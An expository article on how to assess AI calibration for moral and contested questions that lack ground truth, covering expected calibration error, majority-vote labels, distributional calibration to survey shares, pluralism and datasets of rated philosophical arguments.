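# Calibration for AI on Questions Without Ground Truth

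## What calibration means when there is no agreed answer

A forecaster is calibrated when events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Statisticians developed the idea with weather forecasts in mind. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to AI systems, because a doctor who reads "90% sure" on a screen needs to know how often such answers are right.

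The definition of calibration requires outcomes that people can agree on afterwards, such as whether it rained. Many of the questions people ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no ground truth, meaning no agreed correct answer against which to check a response. Examples include whether a joke was cruel, whether someone owes an estranged parent a visit, and whether an act is wrong. One substitute is to name a group of people, have the model predict how that group will judge the question, and compare the prediction with the group's actual answers. A good result shows that the model can predict the group's judgments, but it doesn't show whether those judgments are right.

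### Calibration with an answer key

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days, and it rains on seven of them. On ten other days she gives a 90% chance, and it rains on six. Her 70% forecasts are calibrated, but her 90% forecasts are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

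ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

For the twenty days, this gives (10/20 × 0) + (10/20 × 0.30) = 0.15, where zero is a perfect score. When a system chooses among several answers, its confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer, and that answer is "correct" if it matches the label.

A low ECE does not show that a system's predictions are accurate or informative. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* entry compares a person who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time with one who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated but only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. A system can even achieve an ECE of zero while ignoring its input. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives the example of a classifier that answers "cat, 70%" for each of ten pictures,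 seven of which show cats. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant prediction set to the average success rate.

ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic works through nine predictions in five bins and gets an ECE of about 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into. The choice of bins matters less in larger samples, but it always matters somewhat. These are flaws in the metric, and people can design better metrics, but a contested question has no agreed answer to compare the predictions with.

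### A question with no column for "correct"

Suppose that, when asked whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages without permission, 60% of the reference population (the people whose judgments the model has to predict) say yes and 40% say no. These shares are the human judgment distribution for the question.

Computing an expected calibration error (ECE) requires a confidence value for each answer and a label marking that answer correct or incorrect. The confidence values are easy to record, but nobody can assign the labels without first settling the moral dispute. Another million responses would make the 60% figure more precise but would not supply the labels.

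Researchers who build labelled datasets face the same problem. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that a single true label makes sense for questions like "Does this image contain a bird?" or "What is the capital of Italy?", where people overwhelmingly agree, but says it often does not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the opposing views cannot all hold. The idea that they can all hold fits word meanings well but ethics less well, since many people who object to reading a partner's messages also think that those who see no harm in it are mistaken.

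The 40% may have answered for different reasons. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, separate ambiguity, where the input lacks information that a reader needs, from what they call polyphony, where the meaning is clear and people still judge it differently. Some respondents may picture a couple who share their passcodes. Others may picture a jealous search through a locked phone and still not object. A survey that records only their answers would show 60/40 in both cases. Khurana and colleagues ask, among other things, that a model's output on such questions match the frequency of opinions, which is the sense of calibration that still applies here.

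### Three numbers for one question

A model can attach at least three percentages to the messages question, and they are easy to confuse because each might be written as "60%, wrong".

A model's credence is the probability it gives to a claim, such as the claim that an act is wrong. A model could consistently hold a credence of 0.9 while knowing that four people in ten disagree. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty work with such credences. As the literature review in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) points out, their work concerns competing views within a single agent and does not directly address how that agent should treat other people's confidence.

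It is open to question whether credences in moral judgments have the structure of probabilities. The philosophy paper *Moral Bayesianism* takes its title from the view that they do. Almost all discussions of decisions under moral uncertainty assume this view, but few philosophers have tried to justify it directly. Cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments are beliefs in moral propositions, can support it with the standard arguments about rational belief. The case is less obvious for anyone else. Whatever structure credences have, a survey cannot score them, because a 60/40 split among respondents is compatible with a credence of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1.

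The model can also predict what share of the reference population will call the act wrong. This is an ordinary forecast, and surveying a representative sample of that population would show how accurate it is, within sampling error.

Finally, one can ask the model the question a hundred times, in fresh conversations, and count how often it answers "wrong". This frequency mostly doesn't track the predicted share. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a target of 70% A and 30% B. It gave 70/30 when asked to describe the distribution, but answered A in all 200 calls when asked for one draw at a time.

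The same split appeared on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The distribution produced by a single request was 0.22 from the survey results, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found something similar with three other models on the World Values Survey. They asked each model to predict the opinion of a particular group. On 37% of questions, the top answer in the model's stated distribution differed from the answer it was most likely to give when speaking as a member of that group.

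In both experiments the model was playing a part, so the results are more relevant to the gap between describing and answering than to what a model will tell a user in its own voice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the latter in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They gave 25 models more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas, told them to commit to one course of action, and collected 20 replies to each dilemma from each model. Where ten human annotators split about evenly, a model's replies still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average.

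Researchers can compare this frequency with a survey. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) did so for 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum. The gap between the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts and the commenters' share widened as the commenters disagreed more, reaching about 34 points for GPT models on the most evenly split cases. But it is hard to call that gap an error, because answering "wrong" a hundred times out of a hundred is not a claim about how many people agree. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat their own comparison as a diagnostic and leave open what an assistant should do when people are divided. It would be strange for an assistant to match the survey by giving each user who asked about the messages a random verdict, weighted by the survey results.

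So of the three, only the predicted share is a claim that a survey can directly show to be false.

### Why the majority cannot be the answer key

For years, dataset builders have handled questions with no agreed answer by taking a vote and counting the majority answer as correct. This lets them keep using expected calibration error (ECE).

On the messages question, the model accurately predicts that 60% will answer "wrong". Its top answer matches the majority answer, so it scores as correct. If it predicts a hundred such 60/40 splits accurately, it is correct on all hundred with an average confidence of 60%, so under ECE it is underconfident by 40 points. To bring the error down to zero, it would have to predict 100% each time, which would misdescribe the population on every question.

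*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) made this argument and then tested it on ChaosNLI, a collection of 4,645 short language puzzles. Each puzzle gives a statement and a follow-up, and 100 annotators decided whether the follow-up was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one puzzle, the statement is that an elderly woman is crafting a design on a loom, and the follow-up is that she is sewing. 35 annotators answered that she definitely is, 34 that she definitely is not, and 31 chose neither. The puzzles were chosen because earlier annotators were closely divided on them, so the collection contains far more disagreement than an ordinary dataset.

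On part of the collection, Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a standard text classifier of the time, with a hypothetical predictor that outputs the exact human vote shares for each item. They scored both by ECE against the majority answer and by DistCE, their name for the average total variation distance from the human vote shares.

| | Accuracy against the majority | ECE | Average distance from human shares |
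|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Perfect predictor of the shares | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The perfect predictor ranks last by ECE, and its score of 0.25 does not depend on how the predictions are binned. It always picks the majority answer, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin, while its confidence equals the share of people who gave that answer. Its ECE is therefore 1 minus the average majority share, which was about 75% on these items. This error grows as people disagree more, even when the predictor forecasts their disagreement accurately.

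The middle row concerns temperature scaling, a common repair for miscalibrated classifiers. It divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens every prediction and one below 1 sharpens it, without changing the ranking of the answers. With a temperature of 2.0, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which would look like a solution on its own, but the distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. This was despite Baan and colleagues deliberately tuning the temperature on the test data to show the method at its best. Scaling corrected some of the worst predictions but made some nearly exact ones worse. It also left RoBERTa's predictions more evenly spread across the answers, on average, than the annotators' choices were.

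To judge how large an error of 0.22 is, the team built two stand-in predictors from random samples of 20 votes per item and compared the spread of errors across items. The two stand-ins had almost identical spreads, with a divergence of 0.004 between them. RoBERTa's spread diverged from theirs by 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The stand-ins had an advantage because their 20 votes were among the 100 they were scored against, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

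Later work suggests that fitting to the majority can make calibration worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which annotators agreed on two clusters of examples and split 70/30 on a third. Temperature scaling on the majority labels cut ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. But ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotators' own distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the method chose a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident on the examples where annotators were split. With a real classifier, on photographs that many people had labelled, the method made the predictions less confident, but not by enough. It chose a temperature of 2.03, when matching the annotators' shares required 3.18. These models ended up too confident, whereas RoBERTa ended up not confident enough.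 Majority labels can't reveal either error because they record which answer won but not by how much.

### Calibrated on average and wrong on every question

Tao and colleagues' second yardstick partly fixes this by checking whether the model's top answer matches that of one person drawn at random from the population, rather than the majority answer. That event has a definite outcome. A perfect predictor that gives 60% to "wrong" on the messages question will match a random respondent 60% of the time, so it scores well, as it should.

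ECE pools questions, though, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model might predict that 60% of people will answer "wrong" on each of two questions, when the true share is 90% on the first and 30% on the second. If both questions have the same number of respondents, 60% of all answers are "wrong" and the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the model is 30 points too low on the first question and 30 points too high on the second. It also misidentifies the majority view on the second question.

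*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical version. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. This hidden error is called grouping loss. The paper shows that it can persist even in a classifier that is calibrated and makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same analysis to the confidence scores of language models.

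In medicine the loss is hard to measure because each patient supplies only one outcome, the presence or absence of the disease, and nobody observes the patient's true probability of having it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention an exception for data with several labels per example, which a survey provides. Asking 500 people about the messages gives 500 outcomes for a single question, enough to estimate its true share directly. This makes the loss easier to measure for contested questions than for medical diagnoses.

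That makes a stricter standard practical. A model has distributional calibration on a question when, for every possible answer, its predicted share equals the share of the reference population who give that answer. For the messages question, this means predicting 60% and 40%. Baan and colleagues proposed this standard, calling it calibration to human uncertainty. It is still calibration because a stated probability has to match a frequency, but the repeated trials are now people answering one question instead of the weather forecaster's days. A model that meets this standard on every question is also calibrated in the pooled sense. The reverse isn't always true, as the 90% and 30% pair shows, and giving the average answer to every question doesn't meet the stricter standard either.

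No real model will match every share exactly, so researchers measure how far off it is on each question and report the average. Averaging at this stage is harmless if they use the size of each error and ignore its sign, so that +30 and −30 don't cancel. The standard requires many answers per question. Even with 100 respondents, a true 60% will quite often show up as 55% or 65%. The results also depend on who answered. Baan and colleagues concede that one population's shares are not universally correct, and that a single set of votes may blend subgroups who see the matter differently. The standard also leaves open whether human judgments are the right target at all.

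### When a vote share can be a probability of being right

If 60% of people think something is wrong, it does not follow that there is a 60% chance that it is wrong. Researchers can test this inference for some questions, and the results are not encouraging.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for combining many annotators' labels into one answer with a probability attached. The simplest method uses the vote share as the probability. The paper gives an example with 40 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and 100 annotators. On 20 of the questions, the votes split 60, 20, 10 and 10. If the leading option is correct on 12 of those 20, or 60%, its vote share matches how often it is correct. On the other 20, the votes split 80, 10, 5 and 5, and the leading option is correct on 15, or 75%. That gap of 5 percentage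 points is small, and with only 20 questions it might be chance.

Every step of this depends on knowing which option was correct. Singer and colleagues had reference labels for 39 human-annotated datasets, and the vote share had an average ECE of about 12% across them. The leading answer's share of the vote was generally lower than its accuracy.

If each annotator is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, independently of the others, then in a crowd of thousands the right answer will get close to 60% of the votes, and an answer with that share is almost certainly right. Singer and colleagues proved more generally that as a crowd grows, vote shares stay calibrated only if its members are, on average, almost always right. The proof assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, but people who grew up with the same norms plainly do not err independently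 about ethics.

This 40-point gap looks like the one in the majority-vote problem, but here the correct answers come from outside the vote, so the gap is a finding about the crowd. When the majority vote is itself the answer key, the gap follows from the arithmetic, whatever the truth may be. The two cases are not fully distinct, because some of the 39 datasets cover sentiment and toxicity, and Plank gives toxicity as an example of a question that may have no single true label.

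More elaborate methods were overconfident. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly, had an average ECE of about 14%. Both methods used the same votes, and only comparison with the reference labels showed that one was underconfident and the other overconfident. The messages question has no reference label, so nobody can tell from the votes whether 60% is too high, too low or about right as a probability that reading the messages is wrong.

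## Choosing which judgments the model should predict

A survey can show that a predicted share is wrong, but whoever builds the test first has to decide whom to survey and what to ask. A model that predicts a 60/40 split on the messages question may be exactly right about one group and 25 points off about another, because the groups answer differently.

### One question, several correct distributions

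Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 adults whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages without permission. The firm uses an online panel, which attracts younger people, so 700 of the respondents are under 40. Of these, 72% say "wrong", compared with 48% of the 300 older respondents, which makes about 65% of the whole sample. But half the country's adults are 40 or over, so the firm weights the two age groups equally, and the figure drops to 60%. The firm then asks 20 academic ethicists, and 17 of them say "wrong". Finally, it asks a new sample of the public the same question with "it depends" as a third option.

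The last column of the table gives the total variation distance between each result and a model's prediction of 60% "wrong" and 40% "not wrong". All the figures are invented.

| Target | Wrong | Not wrong | It depends | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, weighted by age | 60% | 40% | not offered | 0.00 |
| The same adults, unweighted | 65% | 35% | not offered | 0.05 |
| Adults aged 40 and over | 48% | 52% | not offered | 0.12 |
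| Panel of 20 ethicists | 85% | 15% | not offered | 0.25 |
| All adults, weighted, with a third option | 38% | 22% | 40% | 0.40 |

Each row is a correct answer to some version of the question. The majority answer reverses among people over 40. Adding an answer option produces the largest gap, which can happen without anyone changing their mind.

Weighting by age makes the sample resemble the country, but statistics can't settle whether the country is the right population. One could argue for counting only adults who live with a partner, or for giving more weight to people who have caught a partner reading their phone. There is also a case for using the ethicists, who have thought about privacy for longer, though 20 people are too few to estimate a share precisely. But anyone who picks the ethicists because they think ethicists are more likely to be right has already taken a view on how moral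 questions get answered.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) leaves open who the target population should be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but advises specifying the group clearly. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds the sociological objection that power, position and institutions shape the views a population expresses, and that not every preference deserves weight. Predicting the distribution of views accurately corrects for neither problem. For example, if a third of a town thinks that women should not vote, an accurate model will give that view a probability of one third.

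### The case for predicting the whole distribution

The main advantage of having a model predict people's opinions is that researchers can check its predictions against surveys, and they already have data for this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA, both built from opinion surveys, as widely used benchmarks for this comparison.

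A distribution also keeps disagreement visible. Sorensen and colleagues complain that researchers usually compare average responses to find out which group a model resembles. On a five-point scale from "fine" to "very wrong", if half the respondents choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3.

Reducing a group's answers to a single verdict also causes problems. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) points out that different methods of combining judgments give different results, with no way to choose among them, and that the combined verdicts may well contradict one another. Suppose three friends are judging whether it is wrong to read the messages. Ann thinks that reading them breaks a promise and that breaking such a promise is wrong, so she condemns it. Ben agrees that it breaks a promise but doesn't think that breaking this one is wrong.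 Carla thinks that breaking such a promise would be wrong but that nobody made one, so neither she nor Ben condemns the reading. Two of the three accept each of Ann's premises, but only Ann accepts the conclusion, so a model that adopts the majority view on each question ends up with inconsistent beliefs. If the model instead predicts the share of the group that accepts each claim, its forecasts of 67%, 67% and 33% are accurate and consistent with one another.

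However, predicting the share of people who would give each response requires someone to choose the population in advance, and Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each response. The shares also leave out people's reasons, and they depend on how many people hold each view, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. An accurate forecast of European opinion on slavery in 1700 would have given the abolitionists a very small share. Perhaps the most serious problem is that readers will mistake a percentage next to the word "wrong" for the probability that the act is wrong.

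### Stating the split and answering in proportion

A model can represent a 60/40 split by stating it, or by telling 60 out of every hundred users that reading the messages is wrong and the other 40 that it isn't. Sorensen and colleagues call the second behaviour distributional pluralism, which means that, for a given prompt, the model is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. They describe such a model as well calibrated to the population, so "calibrated" can refer to either behaviour, although a model can be good at one and bad at the other, as GPT-4o was with its 70/30 target.

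In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) use a factual question to argue against having a model give each answer as often as people hold it. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% weren't sure. A model that answers in those proportions will tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. Stating the split instead gives every user the same information and misleads nobody. The argument also holds where every opinion is legitimate, because a user who gets a sampled answer still hears only one of them.

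This is a good reason not to build an assistant that picks its opinions at random, but it is a less fair criticism of Sorensen and colleagues. They recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for instance to pilot a survey, where a researcher who wants 1,000 simulated respondents needs each of them to give one answer. They also say that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

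For ordinary conversation, Wagner and Abend prefer something closer to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, where one response sets out all the reasonable answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to write such responses. This format can create false balance by making a fringe opinion look as well supported as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, and a predicted distribution would supply those figures. Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to list. One method Sorensen and colleagues propose is to require a minimum level of support, but that would have excluded the abolitionists' view in 1700.

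### From "most people think so" to "it is so"

Wagner and Abend also argue that Baan and colleagues, who proposed calibrating models to human vote shares, confuse the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. A model with access to the scientific evidence should give much less than a 10% chance that the Earth is flat, however many people believe it is.

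The accusation holds against anyone who reads a vote share as a probability of being right, but not against a forecast of what people will say. A forecast that 10% of survey respondents will answer "flat" is accurate, however low the model's own credence in that answer. Wagner and Abend propose that models state probabilities explicitly in their answers, so that users don't have to infer them from how often a model says something. This would work for both the forecast and the model's own credence, provided the model labels which is which.

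A model can follow their advice on the shape of the Earth by using the evidence instead of the population's judgments, but the messages question has no known correct answer to test a credence against.

The inference from "most people think it is wrong" to "it is wrong" needs another premise, for example that most people are right about such things. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar argument, offered as a way to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second premise is already a moral claim, even though it looks like a plain description of how reliable she is. Anyone who accepts it accepts that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it.

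The same problem arises if we replace Aunt Dahlia with 60% of adults, because we then have to assume that the majority is right. That may be true for some questions, but it is a moral claim that needs its own defence, and a larger survey of the same population cannot provide one.

### Matching verdicts and being good at ethics

If people's moral opinions can be wrong, a model's agreement with them doesn't show that it is good at ethics. Yet Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers mostly test for agreement. They reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd-workers' labels or expert opinion. In only ten did researchers test whether the verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds whether or not they matched a particular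 answer. In none did they investigate whether the justifications a model gave were the real basis for its verdicts.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the difference with an analogy from arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not count as good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

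Agreement on outputs can also hide how those outputs were produced. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely language models follow the decision processes of different organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly on this measure, so testing only their outputs would not have revealed which organisation's values they were applying.

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure moral skill more directly. They asked six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than people on any of these five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Several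 models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features in these. Standard test scenarios mostly don't test this skill, because their writers have already removed the irrelevant detail.

To score the first experiment, though, Kilov and colleagues had 590 online participants choose the better answer from pairs. On average, about 72% of raters agreed on the winner. So even this critique of verdict matching relies on majority opinion, though about reasoning instead of conclusions.

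Snoswell and colleagues would replace the answer key with a standard of reasonableness. They want an adviser who gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. A survey could help test some of these qualities, but it can't determine which verdicts are acceptable.

It is still reasonable to predict opinion, as long as nobody presents the prediction as moral competence. A teacher planning an arithmetic lesson could use a system that accurately predicts how many pupils wrongly think division always makes a number smaller. Similarly, a mediator, a hospital drafting a visiting policy or a person about to read someone's messages might reasonably want to know how people will judge an act before deciding whether those people are right.

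### What realists and anti-realists can take from a survey

Moral realists hold that whether reading the messages is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. For them, a survey is at best evidence of the answer, and its value depends on how reliable the respondents are. The flat-Earth example applies directly here.

A realist might hope that a capable model could make better moral judgments than the people it learns from by checking how moral claims fit together. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, explains why this works for ordinary facts. If a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, and the x is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, then it is not in the right-hand column. A reasoner can use such connections between truths to fill gaps and catch errors. Value pluralists doubt that truths about value are connected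 in this way, because kindness may require one thing and honesty another, with no deeper principle to settle the conflict. If pluralists are right, a model has much less basis for correcting popular moral opinion, even if there are moral truths to find.

Opinion and correctness usually remain distinct even for anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Someone who thinks "that's wrong" expresses disapproval can report that 60% of adults disapprove of something without disapproving of it themselves. The survey would settle whether it was wrong only if "wrong" meant "condemned by most people here", and then every reformer in a minority would be mistaken by definition.

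*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* describes a view, taken from the philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, that gives prediction a larger role. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, and there is no common scale for comparing how much each would enjoy it. Whoever gets it, the two have settled on a convention, and they could have settled on a different one. If a moral question is like that, the most a model can do is predict which convention people will settle on. But a poll taken before people have discussed the question may not predict this well.

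In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers a related target, the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks it plausible that some questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, have no objectively correct answer, and that we may still care a great deal that an AI extends our moral practices in a way that is recognisably ours. He accepts that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection, so we still have to choose a population, which here means asking "whose version of philosophy?" On a view like this, the model should predict what a person would say after thinking, rather than the first answer they would give a pollster.

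### Considered judgments

Ought, a research organisation, made an early attempt at this with collaborators at Oxford. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* aims for well-calibrated predictions of judgments that take people time, research and discussion, such as whether a defendant is guilty or how good a research paper is. Enough of these judgments are hard to collect, because one could take five hours and machine learning requires thousands. Ought proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and treating the quick ones as noisy evidence about what the slow ones would have been.

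For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues recruited more than 800 people for two tasks. In one, participants gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for instance that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with access to a search engine and periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Machine learning algorithms had to predict the final probability that a particular participant gave.

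The table shows the mean squared error of several predictors, where lower is better. The statistical model is a regression that pools everyone's judgments of a question.

| Predictor | Political statements | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Statistical model, no slow judgments hidden in training | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Same model, about 97% of slow judgments hidden | 0.127 | 0.114 |
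| Assume everyone gives the true answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The third row gives some support to Ought's idea, since hiding nearly all the slow judgments made predictions only a little worse. The bottom row shows the gap between correctness and opinion. A predictor that used the right answers as its predictions of people's judgments did much worse than one that predicted 50% every time.

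Evans and colleagues nonetheless concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. People's answers after four extra minutes of thought were too similar to their fast ones. Differences between participants were hard to tell from noise, and the best-performing regression used neither the participant's identity nor the question's text. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of 2018 could not learn much from the wording. Today's models could use far more background knowledge, but the slow and fast answers would still be too similar.

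Both tasks had factual answers, so the results don't show how moral judgments change when people deliberate. Evans and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require factual answers. They tried asking researchers how useful particular papers were to their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

Anyone who repeats the exercise with the messages question will also have to define a considered judgment. Respondents could spend an hour alone with the question, read the best arguments on each side, or talk to people who have read a partner's messages and people whose partners have read theirs. Each procedure might give a different distribution of answers, but all of these distributions can be measured, at some expense. What people would think after ideal reflection can't be measured, so predictions of it lack the advantage that made opinion an attractive target, unless one is content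 to score them against other forecasters' reports.

### Rating arguments instead of verdicts

Cooper and colleagues ask people to rate arguments instead of giving verdicts on whole debates, and test whether models give the same ratings. They observe that philosophers seldom settle a large debate, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. For example, it is easier to say that an objection about infinite utilities is nearly irrelevant to someone who has defended utilitarianism only for finite cases than to say whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

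The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 short texts, each text defending a position on a topic such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety or politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, of which Emery Cooper gave 946, Caspar Oesterheld 211 and the other four 301 combined. Rating a short example took them 5 to 15 minutes.

The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. Raters also score correctness (the proportion of the critique that is true), clarity, "dead weight" (material that contributes nothing), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and finally its overall quality. Centrality multiplied by strength is the share of confidence that someone who had found the position convincing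 should lose because of the critique, so a product of 0.25 means they should lose a quarter of it.

Under the rubric, appeals to authority get no credit for strength. For example, objecting to an argument for dualism by saying that most philosophers think dualism is false scores zero unless the objection also includes an actual argument. This mostly prevents raters from treating opinion as evidence of truth. The exception is when a critique claims that something is intuitive. Raters should then combine their own sense of whether it is intuitive with a guess about what the average human would find intuitive, so rating these critiques partly involves predicting opinion.

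Cooper and colleagues score models in two ways. The weighted pairwise ranking error uses only the overall scores. It compares how the model and the human rank two critiques of the same position. The loss is zero if the rankings agree, the difference between the human's two scores if the model reverses them, and half that difference if the model ties them. With human scores of 0.45 and 0.43, a reversal gives a loss of only 0.02, since such a narrow preference may be mostly noise. The losses are averaged over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

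The other measure compares the ratings themselves:

loss = 0.5 × |overall gap| + 0.2 × |gap in (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |clarity gap| + 0.1 × |correctness gap| + 0.05 × |dead-weight gap| + 0.05 × |single-issue gap|

It uses the product of centrality and strength because raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a weak case on a central point or a strong case on a minor one. If the human rates clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall gaps count, each with a weight of one half.

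One critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is that its first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Cooper gave the critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, and agreed with Cooper on everything else, so the model's loss under the formula is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Three human raters gave overall scores between 0.95 and 1.00 to the critique that correctly picked out the second premise.

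The best model Cooper and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, had a ranking error of 0.080, versus 0.173 for random ratings. They could compare the model with people on the second measure. Each row below covers the critiques that another rater had in common with Cooper and gives the average loss against Cooper's first ratings.

| Second rater | Shared critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
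|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

People agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, but not by an enormous margin. To see how much of the remaining disagreement was real, the raters scored 52 critiques independently, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. Individual raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the final average before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 away afterwards, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Each rater's own scores feed into that average, which makes the humans look somewhat better. It is more telling that the raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, because the whole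 approach depends on such agreement being possible.

Three large disagreements remained, and one of them shows a limit of the approach. The position is that lack of money doesn't make people unfree, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it would be counterintuitive to call a person born without legs free to walk but a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only on readers who share the intuition, so a rating of it partly reflects the rater's own view of whether lack of money makes people unfree. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, but they concede that other raters might have produced a different result.

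### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a follow-up that used the ratings as training data. The team asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This yields a fine-grained score in one step, with no written reasoning and no randomness. Before training, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher with this method (0.108) than when it reasoned at length (0.100). For Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.065 and 0.050.

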